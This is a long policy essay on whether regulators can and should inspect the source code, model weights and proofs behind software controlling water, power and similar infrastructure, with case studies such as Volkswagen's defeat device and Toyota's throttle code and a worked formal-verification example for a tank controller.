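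*CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, published in the Canadian policy magazine The Monitor, argues that this treaty article could impede the regulation of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, disagrees. In comments on the agreement's review, CCIA (2025) called the agreement's digital rules flexible enough for governments to adapt their laws. The text partly supports both sides, because it leaves investigations after an accident largely free but obstructs the routine inspections that could prevent one. The review continued through 2026, and in October ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) listed the rules as unchanged.

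The United States has since negotiated a series of "reciprocal trade" agreements, ten of which are compared in CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). The agreement with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, is the most useful for infrastructure regulators. It allows a government to require access to critical-infrastructure software to the extent needed for the infrastructure to function effectively. It also exempts measures taken for prudential reasons, and a footnote in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* extends those reasons to the safety of payment and clearing systems.

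That agreement may never apply. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it was based on, and the next month Malaysia's trade minister called the agreement null and void, as The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* says Malaysia had never ratified it. But RANE's *Malaysia U.S. Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) noted that neither government had given formal notice of termination.

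| Agreement | Who may not demand code | Critical-infrastructure software | Regulators' investigations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | All members | Exempt | No separate exception | In force |
| USMCA | All three members | No exemption | Allowed, with safeguards | In force, under review |
| US–Malaysia | Malaysia | Access allowed where needed for effective functioning | Allowed, with safeguards | Never ratified; Malaysia calls it void |
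| US–Jordan | Jordan | No exemption in the clause | Allowed, with safeguards | Takes effect 60 days after both sides complete their procedures |
| US–Taiwan | Taiwan | No exemption in the clause | Allowed, with safeguards | Takes effect the day after the last notification |

### Speech and searches

An American vendor could also argue that code is speech, so forcing a company to disclose it is compelled speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But courts have generally allowed the government to require factual disclosures in commerce, and in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) another appeals court upheld limits on code because of what the code did when it ran. The objection therefore looks weak against confidential inspection and somewhat stronger against forced publication.

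Giancarlo's constitutional argument about due process and unreasonable searches is harder to dismiss. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, but software vendors probably do not belong among them, so a disclosure law would be safer if it let vendors appeal quickly.

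### What attackers would learn

Obscurity once protected infrastructure software, since few people would spend months studying the code of a pump controller. As RAND has warned, AI is speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anyone can now have a model search published code for weaknesses at little cost.

Hiding a controller's source code still makes an attack harder, but by less than it used to, because an attacker can buy the controller, copy the compiled program from its memory and have an AI analyze it. Meanwhile, people who want to fix the software have to work without the source code unless the vendor shares it.

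Whether publishing a system's code helps attackers or defenders more depends mostly on how fast operators install fixes. Suppose attackers find a flaw within a day of publication and the vendor writes a fix within a week. A web company can install the fix that afternoon, but a waterworks may wait six months for its next planned shutdown, and attackers can use the flaw until then. If the vendor searches the code with AI tools and operators install the fixes before publication, attackers with similar tools will find much less. Attackers have a permanent advantage against old equipment that nobody can update. This is a good reason to keep that equipment's code from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a regulator who can order the equipment's replacement.

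If a regulator collected the code that controls every waterworks in the country, a single break-in could expose all of it. But a regulator can inspect code without storing it. The CFTC stressed in 2016 that it did not want firms' code in a central repository, and said its staff could inspect the code at the firm or on computers without a network connection.

Weights and local settings need the same protection. An attacker with a copy of the weights can search at leisure for sensor readings that the model will misjudge. Local settings show which valves matter at a particular site, which may be more useful to an attacker than the code.

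### Who would read it

A reviewer who reads 200 lines of code an hour would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of work, to read ten million lines, and the vendor would issue many updates in that time. Commenters told the CFTC that its staff would not understand trading code or lacked the resources to try. Tarbert argued for general principles on the related ground that exchanges understand their risks better than the regulator does.

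That is an argument for letting exchanges choose their own controls, but regulators still need to be able to check them. Regulators for water, power and transport could share one technical unit, since none of them is likely to need a full team all year. They could also review only the code that matters for safety. Most of a controller's code handles displays, communications and record-keeping, and a well-designed controller isolates the part that can open a valve. Formal proof reduces the work further, because an expert then needs to read only the specification, which for a single safety function may be a few pages long.

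Many operators cannot disclose the source code of the systems they use because they do not have it. An alliance of commercial trading firms told the CFTC that the vast majority of its members used code from outside suppliers or exchanges. A major supplier, Trading Technologies, said it did not show customers its source code. A hedge-fund association predicted that vendors would stop serving the affected firms if they had to disclose source code.

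In 2016 the CFTC proposed that a firm could get a certificate from its vendor that the software met the rules, and then check whether the certificate was accurate. But the firm would still be liable if the vendor refused to produce the code. Giancarlo called this unworkable, and it does seem unfair to penalize a firm for failing to hand over code it never had.

It makes more sense to place the duty on the vendor, as the EU's AI Act does. If the vendor is abroad and out of reach, an operator can insist on escrow, in which a third party holds the code and releases it under conditions set in the contract, such as an accident or the vendor's bankruptcy. Small water companies might have to buy as a group to get such terms.

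### Whether source code is the right thing to ask for

The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016; final version 2017) argued that source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an automated system to account. A regulator that overcomes all of these obstacles and receives the code may therefore still be unable to hold the system to account.

"Accountable Algorithms" gives several reasons why disclosing source code is not enough to make automated decisions accountable. Laypeople can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. No general method can settle every question about every program, and better tools will not remove this mathematical limit. The reader also can't tell whether the disclosed code is the code that actually ran. Even if it is, its behavior may depend on what other software was on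 the machine, which files were present or what time it was. If a program makes random choices, as in the US diversity visa lottery, reading the code doesn't reveal whether an official drew the winners fairly or picked them.

The claim that governments don't need to see the code rests on other ways to verify a program. A developer can build a program so that certain properties always hold, and supply a machine-checkable proof that they do. Cryptographic methods can then convince an outsider that a secret program has particular properties. Kroll and colleagues stress that developers have to plan for this from the start, because nobody can be certain of a property that the system's design does not guarantee.

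Much of the software in waterworks and substations predates any such planning, so its code remains among the best evidence available. In addition, *Accountable Algorithms* is mostly about fairness to individuals. Its central aim is "procedural regularity", meaning that a system applies the same announced rules in every case. That matters a great deal to a visa applicant, but a controller can consistently apply a rule that bursts pipes. A safety regulator therefore also has to judge whether the rule is a good one, and the code of a conventional controller can help with that.

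It helps much less with a neural network, whose behavior depends on its weights. A small network for the pressure model might have 50 sensor readings as inputs, two layers of 100 artificial neurons, and one output for how far to close the valve. To run it, the computer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats for the next layer. Even this small network has 15,301 weights, counting the constants added at each neuron.

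An inspector who prints out the weights won't learn much either. A weight of 0.37 has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on all the other weights and on which neurons are active. Each of the 200 neurons outputs either zero or a positive number, so there are up to 2^200 (about 10^60) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Many of these can never occur, but each one that does gives the network a different formula for controlling the valve.

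The weights are still useful because they let an inspector run the network on any input, calculate which small changes in the readings would alter its decision, and apply the proof tools now available for some networks. A regulator of neural networks should therefore ask for the weights and the means to run them, and treat the source code as secondary.

### Checking a claim without seeing the program

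Two cryptographic tools let a regulator check some claims about a program that stays secret. The simpler one is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The vendor takes the exact file containing its program and weights, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long.
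3. It gives the fingerprint to the regulator, who records the date.
4. If a dispute arises, the vendor shows the file and the random number to an inspector or a court, which recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two.

The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the program. Without the random number, someone who guessed the contents of a short file could confirm the guess. The vendor also can't swap the program later, since finding two files with the same 256-bit fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

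A commitment settles which program the vendor had on a given date, but says nothing about what the program does. For that the vendor needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An early version from the 1980s uses map coloring. There is a mechanical way to translate a statement such as "the program with this fingerprint turns these inputs into these outputs" into a map. If the statement is true, the vendor can use its secret program to color the map in three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. If the statement is false, no such coloring exists. The vendor then proves that it has a coloring without showing it:

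1. The vendor shuffles the three colors at random, so that red might become blue throughout, and makes a separate commitment to the color of each region.
2. The regulator picks one border at random.
3. The vendor opens the commitments for the two regions on either side, and the regulator checks that their colors differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time.

The regulator only ever sees two different colors chosen at random, which it could have made up itself, so it learns nothing about the program. But a vendor without a valid coloring must have at least one bad border. If the map has E borders, each round catches the vendor with a probability of at least 1/E, and the chance of surviving n rounds is at most

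(1 − 1/E)^n ≤ e^(−n/E).

With a million borders and 20 million rounds, a false claim would survive less than once in 485 million attempts. Modern systems replace the rounds with one short message that takes a fraction of a second to check, although producing it still takes far more computing than running the program.

A regulator could use this to test the pressure model. After the vendor commits to the model, the regulator sends 30,000 hours of realistic pressure records that the vendor has never seen, so the vendor can't have trained the model on them. The vendor returns the model's valve commands with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced them, which rules out an engineer writing the answers by hand. If the commands contain no dangerous error, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that this model fails no more than about once in 10,000 hours.

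This is still a test and has all the limits of testing. But checking a formal proof is also a computation, so a vendor could in principle show in zero knowledge that it holds a valid formal proof about the committed program. The regulator would then have the benefit of a proof without reading the program.

Neither tool lets the regulator check whether the specification is right, whether the pressure records resemble real pipes, or whether the controller in the waterworks is running the committed program. A special chip can sign a fingerprint of whatever program is running, but then the regulator has to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof can only establish a precisely stated claim, so the question "is this controller safe?" must first be replaced with a much narrower claim.

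### Reading the code on the vendor's premises

An inspector who reads the code at the vendor's office can look for problems that nobody defined in advance. Suppose the controller ignores its pressure sensor for ten seconds after every restart. If nobody thought to rule this out in the specification and the test records contain no restarts, a zero-knowledge proof would not expose it, but a competent reader might notice it in an afternoon.

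Inspecting code at the firm also answers many of the objections to disclosure, because the vendor keeps the only copy and the regulator has nothing for hackers to steal. The CFTC and Giancarlo, who disagreed over Regulation AT, both suggested it. The CFTC listed it as one option its staff might choose, while Giancarlo wanted the rule itself to guarantee that staff would review code only at the firm or on computers cut off from the internet.

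On-site review, though, takes up scarce experts for days or weeks, and they may have to return after each major update. Inspectors also remember what they saw, which matters if they later work for a competitor. The vendor controls the room and may restrict which analysis tools the inspectors bring. A zero-knowledge check has none of these drawbacks, and once someone has built it for one version, running it again on the next takes mostly computing time.

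Kroll and colleagues point out that the code disclosed to an inspector may not be the code in use. After reading the code, the inspector can check this by compiling it on an offline computer and comparing the fingerprint of the result with that of the program installed at the waterworks. If they match, the waterworks is running the code that the inspector read. This works only if compiling the same code always produces an identical file, which vendors have to arrange in advance.

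Regulators could require vendors to commit to a fingerprint of their code long before regulators have the staff for reviews or the software for zero-knowledge proofs. Computing the fingerprint takes seconds and reveals no secrets. A vendor that had overwritten the version involved in an accident could no longer pass off a newer one as the original, although, unlike Regulation AT, this requirement wouldn't force vendors to keep old code.

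## Whether disclosure leads to fewer failures

Disclosure rules prevent failures only if firms obey them, someone finds faults in what the firms disclose, and someone fixes those faults before they do harm. There is good evidence that skilled reviewers with access to the code find serious faults, and some evidence that publicizing a security flaw makes the vendor fix it sooner. A rule that let firms decide whether it applied to them has worked poorly. It is mostly unknown whether any of these measures reduces failures in systems that control critical resources.

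### Compliance with disclosure rules

The best-studied disclosure rule for AI concerns hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must check the software for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, although the city's law sets no minimum.

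That autumn, 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets those conditions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Their sample leaned toward firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students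 did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that went only to applicants.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many left out so much data on applicants' race or sex that the true ratios could have been below 0.8. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

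New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of the first two years of enforcement. The responsible city agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency relied on complaints, but when the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

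Infrastructure regulators have some advantages over a city hiring agency. They oversee far fewer firms and often already inspect them. Failures are also easier to notice, since people see a burst water main, whereas a rejected applicant rarely learns that software was responsible. But the EU's AI Act shares the hiring law's main weakness, because it lets a vendor decide whether its own product is a safety component. The hiring law also gave employers a reason to hide bad results, since a published audit could help someone sue them, while the fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day. Confidential disclosure to a regulator reduces that problem.

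A rule can also require an "audit" without requiring anyone to examine the software. The city's rules left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### Volkswagen

American law required carmakers to tell regulators about software that changes how a car's emission controls work. Volkswagen left its cheating software out of those disclosures, and its diesel cars passed laboratory tests for years. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars they had driven on public roads with test equipment on board. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. California's regulator then investigated. Neither it nor the researchers needed the source code to catch the deception, which Volkswagen admitted in September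 2015.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the software worked. An official emissions test prescribes the car's speed at every second, so the distance covered by each moment is known in advance. The engine computer compared the actual distance since the engine started with upper and lower limits set around the official figures. While the distance stayed within those limits, the computer treated the drive as a test and kept the emission controls fully on. Otherwise it weakened them, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

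The researchers wrote a program that searched engine software for such pairs of limits. It analyzed 924 versions, taking less than two minutes for each on average, and found the mechanism in 406. Of those, 333 had at least one test profile switched on. Four versions also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does when a car is on laboratory rollers. These four were apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating.

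These numbers show how quickly a reviewer can find more copies of a known fault, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly one can find a new fault. Contag and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they relied on confidential documents from Bosch, the computer's manufacturer, that had leaked to car-tuning websites. They found a second cheating device, in the Fiat 500X, by hand. It used a timer, and their program could not detect it.

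A careful inspector with routine access to Bosch's documents might have caught Volkswagen earlier by asking why a mechanism labelled an "acoustic condition" in them affected exhaust treatment. This is speculation, and road tests are cheaper. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for detecting such software by testing vehicles, without access to the code.

### Toyota

Two teams read Toyota's throttle software and came to different conclusions. After drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes a review with unrestricted access to the source code, which had more than 280,000 lines for the 2005 Camry. The engineers used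 automated code analysis, timing analysis and model checking, which explores the states that a model of the program can reach. They found no software defect that would open the throttle by itself, but added that this "does not mean it could not occur".

Lawyers suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software. From January 2012, Barr and seven engineers read the code in a secure room in Maryland, according to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Barr's report was more than 800 pages long.

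The team found a way the throttle could stay open. One part of the software, called Task X at the trial, controlled the throttle along with many other functions. If a memory error stopped Task X, the rest of the software could keep running and the engine would keep getting fuel. NASA had listed error-correcting memory among the car's defenses. Barr testified that the car didn't have it, according to an engineer's summary of the transcript in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list.

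Barr and another expert, Philip Koopman, also criticized how Toyota had developed the software. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), they testified that the software had more than 10,000 global variables (data that any part of a program can change), that Toyota did not peer-review its code, and that it had never checked the code of a second processor that came from a supplier.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a 2007 crash that killed one woman and injured another, and awarded $3 million in damages, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021). Barr said the team had found the malfunction that NASA had looked for. But a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not. Toyota had also won both earlier injury cases that reached a verdict after its recalls (Claims Journal, 2013).

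As a safeguard, if Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the second processor was supposed to close the throttle about a fifth of a second later, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016). On that description, the safeguard might not help a driver who was already braking when the task died and kept braking.

One engineer on the same mailing list agreed that the code was poor but doubted that it had caused the crash, partly because the crash recorder supposedly showed the driver pressing the accelerator. That claim is hard to reconcile with NASA's statement that the 2005 Camry's recorder stored no data from before a crash. The car also kept no record of what its software had been doing, so probably nobody will be able to settle whether the code caused the crash. This is a strong argument for requiring controllers to keep logs.

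The two reviews differed in scope and purpose as well as in their conclusions. NASA spent about ten months on the whole throttle system, including wiring, pedals and radio interference, and asked whether the electronics were a likely cause of thousands of complaints. Barr's team spent more than a year, mostly on software. It could build on NASA's work, and it was working for people who wanted to find a fault. A regulator should therefore not take one clean inspection as strong evidence that a program is safe.

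It also helps if outsiders can check the inspectors. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions. The firm has worked for lawyers suing Toyota, but the complaint is reasonable. If NHTSA had published a full list of the protections NASA assumed, someone who knew the circuit board might have noticed the mistake about its memory without seeing any code.

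### California's voting machines

California got quicker results because its law forbids counties to use a voting system that the Secretary of State has not approved. In 2007 the new Secretary, Debra Bowen, hired teams from the University of California to examine three major systems, made by Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. Government Technology reported that they had two months and could study the hardware, documents and source code. Other teams tried to break into the systems.

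The reviewers found security weaknesses in all three voting systems. Critics called the break-ins unrealistic. In a post quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Matt Blaze, one of the code reviewers, replied that the attacks had worked because the built-in protections failed. The state published the code reviews on August 2. The next day Bowen withdrew approval of the systems, then reapproved them with conditions such as stricter security and auditing.

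A fourth vendor, ES&S, missed the deadline for handing over its source code, according to electionline (2007). California Secretary of State Bowen withdrew approval of its system too. ES&S then cooperated, reviewers reported on the code in October, and Bowen conditionally approved the system in January 2008. Electionline put the expected cost of the whole review at $1.8 million, most of it paid by the vendors.

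This is the clearest case of inspection leading to action, but nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. The reviewers found exploitable weaknesses, which is different from finding altered votes, and there were no similar counties under the old rules for comparison. Matt Bishop, who helped lead the review, said its major problem was lack of time, so the teams probably missed other faults.

Bowen could also be strict because at least two-thirds of California's voters had used paper ballots in the previous election, so counties had a fallback. A regulator can't withdraw approval of a town's only water controller overnight unless the staff can still run the plant by hand.

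### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

Security research offers better statistics, because researchers find thousands of flaws and record when vendors fix them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If vendors had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be patched within about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would be patched within about 28 days.

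The result depends on adjusting for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long the flaws in the team's data went unpatched, and the raw curves did not support the belief that vendors patch faster after public disclosure. One possible reason is that researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, which would make secrecy seem more effective than it is. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, so their estimate is more credible than the raw comparison, but they may have missed other differences.

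A patch also helps only once operators install it, so a waterworks that patches twice a year gains little from a vendor that responds in 28 days instead of 69. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports a study of 473 flaws for which attack code was public. When someone published that code before a patch existed, attackers got a head start and companies did not hurry to fix the problem. Kenna Security, which ran the study with the Cyentia Institute, sold software for managing vulnerabilities, and the study covers only flaws that people had learned to exploit. Publishing working attack code is also riskier than publishing the fact that a flaw exists.

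There is less evidence that publishing all of a program's code reduces failures. In 2009 Guido Schryen compared the published flaws of eight open-source and nine closed-source packages and found no significant difference in how severe they were. Such comparisons count only the flaws that people have found and reported, and open code is easier to search, so it could have more known flaws and fewer hidden ones. Publishing code also helps only if people read it. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

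### Incident reports

Incident reporting can prevent accidents when one operator's warning reaches another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential, industry-wide reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots who report honest mistakes some protection from penalties.

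Flying has become much safer since then, but it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed, because airlines also got better engines, flight simulators and devices that warn of approaching terrain. The number of reports isn't a reliable guide either, since a rise may mean more incidents or more willingness to report them. When NASA studied unintended acceleration in Toyotas, complaints had risen when the press covered the subject, and NASA's engineers warned that voluntary reports may not give accurate rates or trends.

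Mandatory reports are somewhat better. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports have helped regulators find individual faults, but they don't include miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Cars that transmit crash data automatically also generate more reports than cars that don't.

Companies can also leave facts out of their disclosures. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. As with Volkswagen, regulators needed a source of information that the company did not control.

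### Why the effect on failures is hard to measure

Nobody appears to have compared failures at water or power operators whose software a regulator has inspected with failures at similar operators whose software it has not. That comparison would be the direct way to find out whether inspection prevents failures.

Suppose one waterworks in a hundred has a serious software failure each year, and inspection halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of years of operation needed in each group is about

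7.85 × (0.01 + 0.005)/(0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700.

A study could compare 470 inspected waterworks with 470 uninspected ones over ten years. If failures were ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many waterworks. The regulator would also have to choose the inspected group at random. If it first inspected the waterworks it was most worried about, as it probably should, those might still fail more often than the others even if the inspections helped.

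Even two review teams can help a regulator estimate how many serious faults a controller has. If the teams examined the same controller without sharing their findings, and each found 20 serious faults, 10 of them the same, then each team would have caught half of what the other found. That suggests a total of about 40 serious faults, including about 10 that both teams missed. The true total is probably higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to find.

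## How a program is proved correct

Reviewers and testers can miss faults, but a proof rules out a stated kind of misbehavior entirely. The method is easiest to follow on a program small enough to prove correct by hand.

### A tank and its invariant

The water in a tank must stay between 1 and 9 meters deep. Each minute, inflow adds between 0 and 0.5 m, and a pump removes 0.8 m if it is on. At the start of each minute the program reads the level. If the level is at least 8 m, the program runs the pump for that minute. Otherwise it keeps the pump off.

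The claim to prove is that a level that starts between 7.2 and 8.5 m will be in that range at every later reading. Let h be the level at one reading, a the inflow over the following minute, and h′ the level at the next reading. The program has two branches, so the proof has two cases:

- With the pump on, h is between 8 and 8.5, and h′ = h + a − 0.8. The lowest possible result is 8 + 0 − 0.8 = 7.2, and the highest is 8.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 8.2.
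- With the pump off, h is at least 7.2 but below 8, and h′ = h + a. The lowest possible result is 7.2 + 0 = 7.2, and the highest is just under 8 + 0.5 = 8.5.

In both cases the level ends the minute between 7.2 and 8.5 m, so the next minute starts under the same conditions and the argument applies again. The claim therefore holds however long the program runs. Computer scientists call a condition an invariant if it is true at the start and every pass through the program preserves it. Someone has to find the invariant before anyone can check it. Here the lower limit is the 8 m threshold minus one minute of pumping, and the upper limit is the threshold plus one minute of the heaviest inflow.

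The requirement itself, 1 to 9 m, also passes both cases, but the narrower invariant is needed because the calculation gives the level only at each reading, not between readings. Within a minute, a cloudburst might deliver the whole 0.5 m before the pump has removed anything. That would raise the level from 8.5 m to exactly 9 m, which is allowed. The narrower invariant rules out a starting level of 9 m, from which the water would rise to 9.5 m.

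Tests could not check every sequence of inflows that the proof covers. If inflow comes in whole centimeters, there are 51 possibilities each minute, so an hour starting from a given level has 51^60 possible sequences, or about 3 × 10^102. The two cases cover them all because they assume only that the inflow stays within its limits. A sensible tester would try only the extremes, such as 8.5 m with the heaviest inflow. That would be enough for this program, but the tester can only know this by going through the two cases.

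Suppose the programmer had typed 8.6 instead of 8. The pump would then stay off at 8.55 m, an inflow of 0.5 m would raise the level to 9.05 m, and the second case of the proof would fail. One such example is enough to show that a program is wrong. A quiz on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, used several versions of binary search, the standard way to search a sorted list. Readers could show that each early version was wrong by finding one input on which it failed, but for the sixth they had to find an argument that it was correct.

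### When the proof is right and the tank overflows

Now suppose the sensor lags by two minutes, so the program acts on an old reading. The water has been at 7.99 m for a while when the inflow rises to its maximum.

| Minute | True level | Reading | Pump for the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.99 m | 7.99 m | Off |
| 1 | 8.49 m | 7.99 m | Off |
| 2 | 8.99 m | 7.99 m | Off |
| 3 | 9.49 m | 8.49 m | On |

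The level breaks the limit, although the original proof contains no error. The proof holds only if the reading equals the level, and this sensor's reading differs from the level.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a useful way to describe what went wrong. The requirement R is about the world: the water stays between 1 and 9 m. The specification S is only about what the program can sense and control: when the reading is at least 8 m, run the pump, and otherwise don't. Facts about the surroundings, E, connect the two, including the limits on inflow, the strength of the pump and the accuracy of the sensor. Anyone who says that the tank is safe needs to show that

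E, S ⊢ R,

meaning that R follows from E and S together. They also need to show that the program does what S says.

The programmer who typed 8.6 wrote a program that departed from its specification, and a tool that compares the two will catch the error. With the lagging sensor, the program meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for the tank. Checking the code against the specification won't reveal that. Someone has to know about the sensor, and that person is more likely to work at the waterworks than at the software company. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) strongly favors formal methods but still calls it a "huge challenge" to show that a specification meets its users' needs.

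Once someone has noticed the lag, they can easily fix the program by lowering the threshold to 7 m and proving it again with the delay in E. If the pump is off, the level two minutes ago was below 7 m, and three minutes of inflow can add at most 1.5 m, so the level at the end of the minute is below 8.5 m. If the pump is on, the level two minutes ago was at least 7 m, and three minutes of pumping can remove at most 2.4 m, which leaves at least 4.6 m. Because the pump removes more than the inflow adds, a level that starts the minute below 8.5 m also stays below it.

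In *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) studied a classic example with the same structure, a small tank whose water level must stay between 1 and 12 inches. The pump that fills it responds two seconds late. The water rises by 1 inch a second with the pump on and falls by 2 inches a second with it off. The controller therefore signals the pump early, at 10 inches when the water is rising (10 + 2 × 1 = 12) and at 5 inches when it is falling (5 − 2 × 2 = 1). The researchers' software confirmed automatically, in 0.4 seconds, that the level stays within these limits.

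Sensors in real plants sometimes give controllers false readings. In December 2005 the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overflowed and its wall gave way. The level sensors had shifted and read too low, so the pumps kept running until water had been pouring over the top for five or six minutes. Staff had noticed the false readings in October and lowered the automatic shutdown level by two feet, but that was not enough. Poor design and construction also contributed to the failure, but a proof of the pump software that assumed accurate readings would not have prevented the overflow.

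A proof can also assume something false about how the computer works. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in a textbook binary search that the textbook's author had proved correct and then tested. The program finds the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. This always works in ordinary arithmetic, but a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so on many machines 1.5 billion plus 1.6 billion gives about minus 1.2 billion. The remedy is to use the machine's actual arithmetic in the proof. SBV, a library for proving properties of programs, does this and reports the overflow.

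All such assumptions belong to the trusted base. A large proof can depend on many of them, and good teams publish the list. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof of an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. The team assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that the compiler translated their C code correctly, and that 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were right. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, they later removed some of these assumptions by extending the proof to the compiled binary code and to system start-up. The seL4 project's website explains that developers still test whatever remains an assumption.

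The proof checker is usually the least worrying item because it is so small. The specification deserves more suspicion. Klein and colleagues concede the cynical point that their proof shows only that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is about a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can review it more thoroughly. The tank's specification is one sentence long, and an engineer who knew the sensor could spot the problem in it immediately.

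### Three kinds of method

Engineers usually prove programs correct with software tools rather than by hand. These tools differ in how much human work they require and in what they can prove.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model of the program and its surroundings, usually with finitely many states, and a property | Confirmation, or a run that breaks the property | Computer time and memory |
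| Static analysis with guarantees | The code, usually with a fixed list of faults such as division by zero | A guarantee that these faults can't occur, or a list of places where they might | Time spent sorting real faults from false alarms |
| Deductive proof | The code, a specification, and invariants that people mostly supply | A proof that a proof checker can recheck, or a list of steps still unproved | Expert labor |

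Model checking, which NASA used on Toyota's throttle software, tries every state the model can reach. If the tank's level comes in whole centimeters, there are 801 levels between 1 and 9 m and 51 possible inflows from each, so a computer can try all 40,851 combinations in an instant. With the lagging sensor and the threshold at 8 m, the model checker would return a run of levels such as 7.99, 8.49, 8.99 and 9.49 m, from which an engineer can see what to fix.

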